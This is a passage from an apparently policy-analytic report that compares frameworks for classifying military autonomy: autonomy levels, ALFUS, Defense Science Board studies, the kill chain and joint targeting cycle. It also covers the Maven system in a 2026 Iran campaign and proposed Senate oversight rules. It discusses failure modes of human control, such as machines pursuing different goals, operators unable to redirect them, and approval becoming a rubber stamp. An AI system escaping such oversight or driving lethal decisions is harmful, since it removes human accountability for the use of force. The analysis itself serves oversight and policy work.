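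An architecture can show which program sends tasks to which vehicles, so it may be a better guide to authority over forces than a level number. But it does not specify which decisions require a human, and the Navy would still need a separate rule for whether the coordination software may send the drones somewhere new without human approval.

These examples do not show that programmes for uncrewed combat aircraft have abandoned autonomy levels. The Dutch work on naval boats still used an adapted NASA scale in 2026.

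### The problem with a single ladder

The control levels combine at least three properties in one number. The lower levels mostly describe capability, such as diagnosing a fault. Level 5 adds more vehicles, and the upper levels add freedom from supervision. The scale is reasonable as a development plan because these properties often grow together in a research programme, where engineers usually get one aircraft to fly reliably before they try twelve.

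The scale works badly as a classification because the properties it combines can vary separately. According to the 2005 roadmap, Condor, an experimental US aircraft, had achieved "fully autonomous flight" by 1989, since it could take off, fly and land without human intervention. Yet the roadmap places "fully autonomous swarms" at level 10. Both descriptions are fair, but the first refers to how a single aircraft flies and the second to how a whole group behaves.

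As a result, a simple swarm that waits for permission before every move can rank above a sophisticated, unsupervised aircraft. Newman (2020) goes further in *Coming to Terms*, calling the idea of "levels of autonomy" unsound in aviation. ALFUS avoids much of this ranking problem when users keep its three axes separate, but the problem returns when they average them.

The strait decisions show the limits of both schemes:

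| Decision | Autonomous Control Levels | ALFUS |
|---|---|---|
| A: assigning forces to the strait | Outside, since headquarters software is not an aircraft | Outside, unless the software is part of an uncrewed system |
| B: ranking forty targets | Outside | Outside, with the same exception |
| C: dividing the search area | Level 6, or 8 if "distributed control" decides the matter | High independence, with complexity mostly from collaboration |
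| D: striking a launcher | Level 4 by number of aircraft, level 8 by choice of target | High independence, with complexity mostly from precision and recognition |
| E: firing on an incoming missile | Outside | Doubtful, since the gun is on a crewed ship |

Both schemes can handle an unarmed group of drones, but they fail Test 1, on unarmed systems that direct forces, when the system is headquarters software. ALFUS defines its subject as a powered physical system with no human operator aboard its main parts. Supporting components can also count, so the software in A might qualify if it directed uncrewed boats, but it would not qualify if it moved two crewed frigates. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in 2014 that the discussion of autonomy had centred on vehicles, even though software might also plan the flow of forces in a campaign.

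Test 2 compares the drone's strike with the frigate order while keeping the human's position constant. The control levels cannot grade the order as it stands, so the test assumes that the two frigates are uncrewed and coordinate their own movements, and that the same officer must approve both the strike and the move. The ships would reach at least level 5, above the drone's level 4 on the roadmaps. The scale partially passes, since it separates one machine from several, but the ships would get the same level whether they left a convoy undefended or sailed around the harbour in formation.

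## Two Defense Science Board studies: levels of command, and software without a vehicle

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, recommended dropping autonomy levels after they had appeared in the department's roadmaps for ten years. The Board's 2012 study of autonomy proposed sorting delegated decisions partly by their place in the chain of command, and its 2016 study gave software without a vehicle its own category. The Board is no longer a separate body. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, as the War Department (2026) announced under the Pentagon's new name.

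### Why the Board rejected levels

A twelve-member task force wrote the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its members included David Woods, who co-authored the "law of stretched systems". The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them of little help to designers.

Like other critics of levels of autonomy, the Board objected that a single number cannot describe a machine that performs several functions at different levels, or one whose division of work with people changes during a mission.

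The Board also thought the armed services had misread Sheridan's levels, which describe how a human and a computer are sharing work at a particular time. The services had turned them into development plans, in which each higher level was the next thing to build. Engineers then concentrated on what the computer could do alone and neglected the displays and controls people needed to work with it.

According to the Board, this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but fail when conditions change, so armed forces need extra people to compensate. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare programmes that used levels with those that did not. The Board also blamed hurried wartime deployment, which could have caused many of the same problems.

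Finally, the Board worried that levels of autonomy encourage commanders to imagine machines beyond anyone's control. It said that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This is only partly reassuring, because a commander who orders the launch of a Harpy supervises it in this sense even though nobody confirms which radar it will attack.

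### Three views of a design

Instead of assigning a level, the Board wanted designers to examine each system from three points of view:

- The cognitive echelon view covers whose work the software supports or takes over, from the pilot of one vehicle to the commander of a mission.
- The mission timeline view covers when the software does it. Before take-off, it might plan a route and set limits on what the vehicle may do. During the mission, it might notice that the plan is out of date. Afterwards, it might land the vehicle and sort the data.
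- The system trade-offs view covers what the automation does to the rest of the operation.

The Board listed five trade-offs, which this table applies to the strait:

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | The system fails in unfamiliar conditions | Software that ranks real launchers well is fooled by decoys |
| Efficient or thorough planning | The system follows an outdated plan | Drones keep searching a shore the launchers have left |
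| Central or distributed control | Coordination takes too much effort | Headquarters loses track of which drone is where |
| Local or global view | People have too much data and decide slowly | Staff watch video of one launcher and miss boats laying mines |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | Today's strikes use up the weapons that tomorrow's escorts need |

The Predator, a large US drone, illustrated several of these problems. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. The Predator's extra data required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* cites the study's forecast that new wide-area cameras could raise the number of analysts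 needed for each patrol from 19 to 2,000. The shortage was of people to do the work on the ground, so better flying software would not have solved it.

### The echelon view, role by role

The task force's chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), present the echelon view's roles and functions in their briefing *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

| Echelon | People | Main functions |
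|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Pilot, sensor operator | Steering, managing sensors and weapons, communicating, detecting faults |
| Section | Section leader, team leader, team members | Planning and replanning a mission, coordinating several vehicles |
| Mission | Mission commander, executive officer, intelligence analyst, support staff | Assessing the wider situation, planning for it, preparing for contingencies |

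Any of these functions can belong to a human, a computer or a mixture of the two.

At the vehicle echelon, software moves the controls to follow a list of waypoints, points the sensors and converts raw data into target tracks. Most military autonomy in 2012 was at this echelon. The echelon also includes weapons management, so the strike in decision D belongs here.

A section leader looks after several vehicles. Software can help by proposing plans, watching for failures and keeping the vehicles coordinated. In decision C, the drones do this job themselves.

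The mission commander mainly matches resources to objectives. The Defense Science Board's example was assigning dozens of aircraft or other platforms, each with a choice of sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. Staffs did this largely by hand, and the Board thought the task was well suited to optimisation software. This assignment problem is very close to the ranking and pairing in decision B. The software that moves the frigates in decision A would also be at this echelon, since it plans for the whole operation.

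The echelon view passes Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces, because it covers planning software whether or not the software controls a vehicle. It also does better than most of the earlier frameworks on Test 2, which compares the drone's strike with the frigate order when the same officer must approve both, because it classifies the strike as weapons management at the vehicle echelon and the order as planning at the mission echelon.

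This result depends on classifying by function. An admiral who approves every launcher strike is doing vehicle-echelon work from a senior headquarters, but classifying by rank would put the strike in the top row. The top row also includes both programs that sort video for intelligence analysts and programs that assign frigates, so a classification needs to name the function as well as the echelon.

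The view also has no level above the mission commander, although the chain of command continues well above that role. It would therefore place both an order to two frigates and an order to every ship in the theatre at the mission echelon.

The view also does not record how much the machine decides. Software that suggests moving the frigates and software that moves them go in the same place in the table. A full record would have to include who approves the order. That would bring back something like the levels of autonomy the Board wanted to abandon, though for one function at a time.

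### Autonomy in motion and at rest

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, in practice a software algorithm, that may act within specific boundaries. It excluded machines that follow fixed rules, which it called automated. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal. This definition is stricter than that of the 2012 study, which counted any capability that people delegate to a machine. A pressure mine would not qualify as autonomous under the 2016 definition, and the ship's gun in decision E might not either.

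The 2016 study divided intelligent systems into autonomy in motion and autonomy at rest. Systems in motion have a presence in the physical world, as robots and self-driving vehicles do. Systems at rest operate in software, and include planning and expert advisory systems. Amazon uses software at rest to recommend products and robots in motion to carry shelves around its warehouses.

The Board recommended ten projects that the Pentagon could start at once. It did not sort them into the two categories, but most are easy to place:

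| Project | What the system would do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack warnings | Combine secret and public data to spot attacks | At rest |
| Onboard sensing | Select useful images on an aircraft and transmit only those | Both |
| Seized media | Build a picture of enemy networks from captured phones and computers | At rest |
| Radio spectrum | Share out frequencies and coordinate jamming | Mostly at rest |
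| Clearing sea mines | Find and destroy mines, with a remote operator confirming each identification | In motion |
| Cyber response | Choose a way to stop an attack and carry it out | At rest |
| Laying sea mines | Send a large uncrewed submarine to release smaller ones that wait for ships | In motion |
| Air support for small units | Share out requests from ground troops among ten or more drones | In motion |
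| Predictive logistics | Forecast needs and adjust supply plans | At rest |
| Movable warehouse | Plan deliveries for a robotic warehouse that can deploy quickly | Both |

Software "at rest" can act as well as give advice. The cyber project, for example, would block attacks faster than people could decide what to do. In *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, Zenko considered it the most notable of the ten projects.

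Autonomy "in motion" can also include authority over forces. In the air-support project, 10 to 40 drones would serve small units spread over a large area. Soldiers would state an objective, and the drones would divide the work among themselves. If two platoons asked for help at once and only one drone was near enough, the software would have to decide which platoon to help first. That is a larger decision than any the drones make in C, where everyone wants the same shore searched. The Defense Science Board considered communications essential for this squadron only when lethal force was involved. People would therefore keep control of the engagement, while the drones could set priorities among friendly units without human approval.

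The proposal closest to decision A was one of five longer-term "stretch problems". US air forces work from a daily order that assigns aircraft to missions. The central plan behind it took 12 hours to prepare, needed up to 50 people for a large operation and had to be ready 24 hours before the missions began. The Board wanted software that could produce a new plan and order within an hour of target development. Planning would then continue in the background during the operation, helping the commander redirect aircraft as events changed.

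The Board argued that a capable enemy could start one plan as a decoy and switch to another when it was too late for US planners to respond. The existing process already struggled against less capable enemies. According to an analysis the Board cited, almost 80 percent of the targets struck in Operation Iraqi Freedom were outside the formal order. These are good reasons to plan faster, but a commander who receives a new plan every hour has less time to find out what it leaves undefended.

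### Trust and failure

The 2016 study treated trust as the main obstacle to wider use of autonomy. Engineers have to make a system reliable before anyone uses it, and people then need to be able to tell during an operation whether it is still working within its competence. The Board thought too much trust could lead to misuse as easily as too little.

The study described several ways that teams of people and machines can fail. A machine may have different sensors from its human partners and so interpret the situation differently. It may not detect that it is operating in conditions it wasn't designed for, for instance when an enemy sends false GPS signals. Its operators may be unable to see what it is doing, predict its next action, redirect it or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. If it learns in service, its behavior may change so much that earlier test results no longer apply.

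The human and the machine may also pursue different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, for example, the crew was trying to stay on the landing path while the flight computer was abandoning the landing. In the strait, a commander might want to keep ships moving while the software in A is working to destroy as many launchers as possible. Each order to a frigate could look reasonable until the convoys stopped for lack of escorts.

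The Board's remedies included independent "red teams" that look for weaknesses at every stage, and testing that continues after a system enters service. It suggested giving people a record of each machine's training, like a soldier's service history. It also wanted to let only humans change the mission or the rules of engagement. Under that rule, the software in A could move frigates to keep the strait open but could not give up the strait to protect something else.

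The rule depends on how narrowly the mission is written, and the Board left room for exceptions to other limits. In one of its diagrams, a human "on the loop" can allow a machine to act outside its designed constraints to take advantage of an opportunity, whereas the sailor in E is on the loop to stop the gun. The Board's supervisor could expand the machine's authority during an operation, so a record of its limits at launch might soon be out of date.

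Failures of autonomy at rest can be harder to notice than failures of autonomy in motion, because a poor ranking in B looks much like a good one, while a drone that flies the wrong way shows up on a tracking screen. The Board called command and control one of the most contentious uses of autonomy. It said such software must be able to explain and justify its recommendations, though an explanation would help the staff in B only if they had time to read it.

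### The division in the strait

| Decision | 2012 echelon view | 2016 division |
|---|---|---|
| A: assigning forces to the strait | Mission | At rest, if software assigns them |
| B: ranking forty targets | Mission | At rest |
| C: dividing the search area | Section | In motion |
| D: striking a launcher | Vehicle | In motion |
| E: firing on an incoming missile | Vehicle, by analogy, since the gun is on a crewed ship | In motion, if the gun counts as autonomous |

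The 2016 division passes Test 1 because it has a category for the software that moves the frigates and for B, which the Red Cross definition and the Pentagon directive leave out. But "at rest" also covers a program that schedules engine overhauls, so a reader can infer little from that label about a program's authority over forces.

The division fails Test 2. It gives the strike and the frigate order different labels, but for the wrong reason: the drone counts as "in motion" because it flies. If headquarters software proposed a single missile strike instead, both decisions would be labeled "at rest", although one would destroy a launcher and the other would redeploy two ships.

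A network that plans and directs vehicles is also hard to classify. Suppose headquarters software writes the search plan in C, sends it to the drones and revises it as they report back. The Board said that autonomy is a property of a whole system rather than a component, so the network would count as in motion. But a navy that bought only the planning program could reasonably call it at rest. Similarly, software that sends orders to the frigates' crews is at rest, but if the navy replaced the frigates with uncrewed ships, the same order from the same program would come from a system in motion.

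In 2012 the Defense Science Board had warned against separating vehicle autonomy from software autonomy in this way. It argued that programmers use the same methods whether hardware or software carries out the result, and that separating the two leads to duplicated work and incompatible programs. It also advised the services to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, so they could upgrade it without returning to the original manufacturer. This advice is consistent with the warning, because buying the software separately does not make it a different kind of autonomy.

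A description of a network would be clearer if it listed the functions: the program assigns search areas, each drone steers itself, and an officer approves strikes. The only information the labels "at rest" and "in motion" would then add is whether each function has a physical presence.

### What later plans kept

Pentagon plans reflected the studies' themes more clearly than their classifications. According to Harper, in *Pentagon seeks smarter machines for future combat*, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that studies by the Board and the Pentagon had repeatedly pointed to "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". This fits the Board's 2012 argument that designers should concentrate on how people and computers work together.

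The language of levels was still in use in 2015, when the Air Force launched its vision for autonomy. Its chief of staff promised benefits from "increased levels of system autonomy", according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*. This may have been only a figure of speech, since people can talk about more or less autonomy without using a numbered scale.

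Several plans covered both vehicles and software, though not always because of the Board. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* referred to "unmanned systems and autonomous software" a year before the 2016 study appeared. A later volume by Greg Zacharias, the service's former chief scientist, deals with machines that, according to Air University, may be "individual vehicle platforms or networked enterprises". "Networked enterprises" suits a network that plans and directs vehicles better than the Board's term "at rest" does. A draft U.S. Army strategy called for robotic and autonomous systems to organise and prioritise data for commanders as well as to move supplies.

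*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) described a similar split in US plans, between AI in physical systems and AI that operates virtually. But its examples of virtual operation were cyber operations and electronic warfare, and software that assigns ships fits neither description well.

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, continued to apply to weapons. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 update left the core of the directive unchanged.

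People also continued to argue over definitions, which the Board had called a waste of time and money. Chesebrough described the problem in *Defense Department Struggles to Define Autonomy*, when James Mattis was defense secretary. More recently, industry executives complained in War on the Rocks that some suppliers use "autonomous" for anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system. These executives sell autonomy to the Pentagon, so they have an interest in how it defines the term, but their complaint suggests that neither of the Board's schemes became a shared standard.

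The Board's advice to manage a system from design through service had not become settled practice either. In September 2025, *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, by retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025), still urged the department to adopt a comprehensive framework for developing and using autonomous systems throughout their lives.

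## Autonomy along the targeting cycle, from finding a target to assessing the strike

Armed forces divide the work of attacking a target into steps, so one way to classify a machine is by the steps it performs. US and NATO doctrine uses two sequences. The kill chain covers a single attack. The joint targeting cycle is a wider staff process that begins with a commander's objectives and includes a phase for assigning forces.

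### The kill chain

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They also apply to non-lethal actions such as information operations, and even to airdrops. This table applies them to a missile launcher in the strait:

| Step | What a machine can do | What an error can cause later |
|---|---|---|
| Find: detect a possible target | Flag a vehicle in drone video | Nobody looks for a launcher the software missed |
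| Fix: confirm what and where it is | Compare several sensors and calculate coordinates | Every later step treats a bus as a launcher |
| Track: keep watching it | Follow the vehicle and estimate how long it will stay | The weapon hits a place the launcher has left |
| Target: choose a weapon and get approval | Check the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, rank weapons | An outdated list clears a protected building |
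| Engage: order and carry out the attack | Transmit the order and guide the weapon | People die, and nobody can reverse it |
| Assess: find out what happened | Compare images from before and after | Forces strike a wreck again, or ignore a launcher that still works |

Early errors are hard to correct because later steps tend to build on earlier results without rechecking them. If software labels a bus as a launcher at the fix step, the tracker may follow the bus perfectly and the weapon may hit exactly where the staff aimed it. The doctrine gives people two main chances to notice the error. At the target step, they check the law, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites. At the engage step, they confirm again that the target is hostile, but neither check helps much if the software's label is the only evidence.

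The target step can take the longest because it involves so many checks, which makes it an obvious place to use software. The steps can also overlap or run out of order. If sensors lose a vehicle, the staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. They can also trace recorded data back from an attacker to the base it came from, as US forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan. An armed drone that detects its own target can find and fix it almost simultaneously, and may then attack without a lengthy approval process.

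### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

The kill chain assumes that someone has already decided what kinds of target matter and which forces are available. Those decisions belong to the joint targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* divides into six phases:

1. End state and commander's objectives: the commander sets out what the operation should achieve.
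2. Target development and prioritisation: analysts study the enemy's systems, check the intelligence on possible targets and rank them.
3. Capabilities analysis: the staff work out which weapons or other means would suit each target.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment: the commander approves all or part of the list, and the staff match available forces and sensors to the targets.
5. Mission planning and force execution: units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
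6. Assessment: the staff judge whether the attacks had the intended effect and what to do next.

The kill chain takes place within phase 5. The phases can overlap, and the results of phase 6 feed back into phase 1.

NATO has its own doctrine for the process, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, most recently issued in 2021. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the cycle under an earlier edition. NATO's political leaders approve broad sets of targets before phase 1 begins. In the strait, they might approve "missile forces", and phase 2 would turn that into forty specific candidate targets.

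Phase 2 is one of the longest. Analysing a single enemy system can take months because the staff need to understand how its parts depend on one another. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers those they identify too late to include, or whose status changes after planning. In US joint doctrine, deliberate targeting normally covers operations 24 to 72 hours ahead, and dynamic targeting covers the current day.

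The distinction between deliberate and dynamic targets depends on time, and the U.S. Air Force warns against equating it with the distinction between fixed and mobile targets. A launcher that returns to the same shelter every night can be a deliberate target. A headquarters that the enemy sets up in a warehouse this afternoon would be a dynamic one, even though the warehouse cannot move.

Dynamic targeting happens entirely within phase 5, but it relies on earlier phases for priorities, rules of engagement and aircraft that planners have kept on call. It can also disrupt the plan, because commanders may divert aircraft or sensors from less important targets.

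An operation that runs out of prepared targets has to rely more on dynamic targeting. According to Ekelhof, NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that prepared targets could run out within days or weeks. Ekelhof thought NATO could not solve the problem just by hiring more people, which is a large part of the case for software.

### Whether earlier human decisions are enough

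Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, and that those who debate only the moment of weapon release therefore misjudge how much control people have. Ekelhof draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, gives the example of an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. Satellite signals guide the bomb. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

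A human is in the loop for this attack, but people made most of the judgements behind it hours or weeks earlier. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control". Replacing the pilot with a machine would remove less human judgement than replacing the people who chose the compound.

Ekelhof also disputes where target selection happens. The Red Cross treats it as a critical function of a weapon, but Ekelhof places much of it in phase 2, before a weapon is launched. Software that selects the data shown to analysts, or labels a person in a video as a combatant, can influence which targets reach the approved list, so it may matter at least as much as software inside a weapon.

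Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that weapons performing targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, provided that a state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons.

Others reply that earlier decisions cannot replace judgement at the time of attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call a Dutch approach "deeply problematic", especially where civilians are present, because it leaves a weapon without human restraint after deployment. They think milder controls might be enough for some defensive systems or in very limited settings. The campaign group Article 36 would not accept the F-16 example as a model either. It argues that a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not exercise real control.

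Ekelhof's argument works well when the weapon strikes the same object that people approved, as it usually does with the compound. It works less well for the drone in decision D, because nobody has seen its target at launch. Even a building can change between approval and attack, so US doctrine requires the staff to keep validating a target until the strike.

As with the Patriot crew in 2003, a late decision helps only if the person making it has better information. The F-16 pilot could not have noticed a family sheltering in the compound. A drone watching the building for an hour beforehand might have been a better safeguard, even if someone far away gave the final approval.

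Ekelhof acknowledges that distributed control also has drawbacks. Each decision limits the next one, and adding software to the chain can shift responsibility or leave nobody accountable. In the F-16 case, the pilot relies on the staff, the staff rely on the intelligence, and the person who entered the coordinates may not know when anyone will use them.

### Horowitz and Kahn's three stages

Horowitz and Kahn's October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations divides military operations into three stages: the decision to start an operation, operational targeting, and the use of particular weapons against the chosen targets. In operational targeting, commanders choose targets, sometimes with decision-support software. Between the second and third stages, people decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to the weapons' operators.

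The division helps explain why narrow AI and large language models raise different problems. A weapon usually needs narrow software that can run on board and that engineers can test thoroughly. Horowitz and Kahn do not yet see what large language models would add to a weapon. US forces already use these models at headquarters, in the second stage.

The stages are less useful for separating engagement from command. The second stage includes most of the joint targeting cycle, so it covers both ranking launchers and assigning ships to attack them. The boundary between the second and third stages is also unclear for decision D, because the drone does some of the targeting itself after launch.

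### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

The company Palantir builds Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon project to have AI analyse drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its functions from demonstrations, company documents and interviews. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) adds, from a Pentagon release, that it also helps move strikes through the chain of command for approval. Together they cover much of the kill chain:

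| Part of the process | What Maven can do |
|---|---|
| Find and fix | Mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video for analysts to check |
| Target development | Combine intelligence sources and look for patterns across thousands of detections |
| Target | Rank aircraft or other assets for a strike by time, distance and fuel, and assist with approval |
| Engage | Let a user order the strike |
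| Assess | Show the effects through surveillance feeds |

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude language models, which let staff ask questions in ordinary language and can suggest courses of action. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the whole of Maven. Chatham House noted in March that it was unclear exactly how US forces were using Maven in Iran, so the table shows the system's capabilities rather than its role in each strike.

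US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* puts Central Command's total at more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each target. Staff can prepare the first day of a campaign long in advance through deliberate targeting, and many people can work at once. The later pace of one target every three to five minutes is probably a better indication of the daily workload because staff had to keep finding new targets, but neither figure shows how long people spent on each decision.

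The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to Maven. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans always made the final decision on whether to engage a target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* rejects the idea that algorithms turn raw data into finished, approved targets by themselves, but warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may start to drive human decisions. Critics in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* fear that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Cooper's statement does not settle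 whether it is, because it does not cover how much people checked before deciding.

The most serious known error came on the first day, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. According to Klare, the New York Times had reported by May that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not by itself show what part Maven played.

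The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, and the technology scholar Kevin Baker argues that Maven selected it because nobody had updated a database. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes Baker's conclusion that other people had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". It also mentions speculation that Claude was involved, but Baker put much more of the responsibility on Maven and the officials behind it.

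If Baker is right, the error was in target development, and every later step could have worked as designed. An officer who approved the strike from the same record would have seen a military compound. This supports Ekelhof's view that the earlier phases deserve more attention. It also supports the reply to Ekelhof, because checking the building again that morning might have shown that it was a school.

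In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The Senate's provisions on the kill chain

Senator Mark Kelly was discussing rules for military AI with other lawmakers in March, according to Government Executive's *Senator eyes updating NDAA with AI use guidance* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today reports that these rules largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and take substantial parts from one of Kelly's.

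It would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law. Its more specific provisions apply to different parts of the kill chain:

| Provision | Where it mainly applies |
|---|---|
| People can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control | Engage, and any earlier step the system performs alone |
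| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Track and engage |
| Systems keep records of target selection data and logic | Find, fix and target |
| The Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses | After the strike |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Engage, for nuclear weapons only |

The record-keeping rule would be the most useful after an incident like Minab, because investigators could see which data led to the target's selection. Its value would depend on whether it covered planning software as well as weapons. A switch that stops a missile would not have helped if everyone involved believed the building was a military compound.

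The nuclear provision would bar AI from the decision to launch. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so software could still help with the separate step of choosing what a nuclear weapon would hit.

A separate intelligence bill may apply to an earlier part of the cycle, phase 2, when intelligence agencies help check the intelligence behind targets. According to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, the bill would make these agencies' use of AI more transparent and accountable, including in decisions with potentially lethal consequences.

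The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the defence bill to the full Senate. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate text was still a draft in mid-October, when Horowitz and Kahn complained that it regulated military AI in too much detail. None of the provisions that Arms Control Today describes limits software that assigns forces.

### The strait decisions and the two tests

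| Decision | Kill chain | Joint targeting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A: assigning forces to the strait | Outside | Phase 1 for the objective, phase 4 for forces assigned to targets |
| B: ranking forty targets | Target, if the staff are choosing today's strikes | Phase 2 for the ranking, phase 3 for the weapons |
| C: dividing the search area | Find | Phase 5 |
| D: striking a launcher | Find to engage | Phase 5, within limits people set earlier |
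| E: firing on an incoming missile | Find to engage, in seconds | Mostly outside |

B can move between columns during a single day. In the morning, staff might use the software to prepare the next day's target list, which is deliberate targeting. In the afternoon, they might use it to choose a weapon to strike a launcher that a drone has just found, which is the target step of the kill chain. They would then have far less time to question the software's answer.

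E fits the kill chain but not the wider targeting cycle. Ekelhof excludes self-defence from the analysis because nobody goes through an elaborate targeting process when a missile is approaching. People decided in advance how to set up the gun and when to let it fire, but the sailor has no target list and no earlier approval of this particular target. The argument that people exercised control in earlier phases is therefore weaker here.

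Forces are formally assigned in phase 4, though phase 1 determines what they are for. In phase 5, a commander can also reassign them by diverting aircraft to a new target.

Test 1 is whether a framework covers unarmed software that directs forces. The kill chain fails because it has steps for finding and tracking a target but none for deciding what the whole force should do. The joint targeting cycle partly passes. In A, the software gives launchers priority over radar stations (phase 2) and sends drones to search the shore for launchers (phase 5). It also moves two frigates from escort duty to the strait. That order belongs in phase 4 if the frigates are going to attack launchers, but it falls outside the cycle if they are going to protect merchant ships, because they then have no target.

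The cycle also passes only part of Test 2, which compares the drone's strike with the frigate order when the same officer must approve both. The strike falls in phase 5, and the order falls in phase 4 if the frigates have a target. But an order to the whole fleet would also fall in phase 4, and the phases don't show how much of the decision the software made.

US doctrine on dynamic targeting distinguishes more clearly between authority to engage a target and authority to redirect forces. The US Air Force says that authority to engage should go to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operators, and that it can sometimes pass to the aircrew. The air commander can redirect units under their own operational or tactical control, but needs another commander's approval to redirect any others. A pilot may therefore be allowed to fire on a launcher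 but not to call in another service's aircraft to help.

Software like Maven can make it hard in practice to tell a decision to strike from a decision to reassign forces. Suppose the software ranks the aircraft that could attack a launcher, and the top one is already protecting a convoy. A user who orders that aircraft to strike is also deciding to leave the convoy with less protection, but may not notice this if the screen shows only the time to strike, the distance and the fuel.

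## Autonomy in operational planning and the direction of forces

A headquarters' plan usually determines whether a warship escorts a convoy or hunts missile launchers. Software can help by gathering facts, drafting options or moving units once the operation is under way. Some recent frameworks classify machines by what they may do in planning and directing operations, so these frameworks address authority over forces more directly than a definition of a weapon can.

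### From a mission to orders

The US armed forces plan joint operations under Joint Publication 5-0, which they revised in December 2020, according to The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*. The planning process has seven steps, shown in a diagram in The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*. This table applies them to the strait:

| Step | In the strait | Result |
|---|---|---|
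| 1. Planning initiation | A headquarters learns that it must protect shipping | Information |
| 2. Mission analysis | Staff work out what the task requires and which ships are free | Information |
| 3. Course-of-action development | Staff draft plans to escort convoys, hunt launchers or do some of each | Options |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis | Staff test each plan against likely enemy responses | Information about the options |
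| 5. Course-of-action comparison | Staff score the plans against set criteria | Ranked options |
| 6. Course-of-action approval | The commander chooses, changes or rejects a plan | A decision |
| 7. Plan or order development | Staff write the details, and the commander issues the order | Forces committed |

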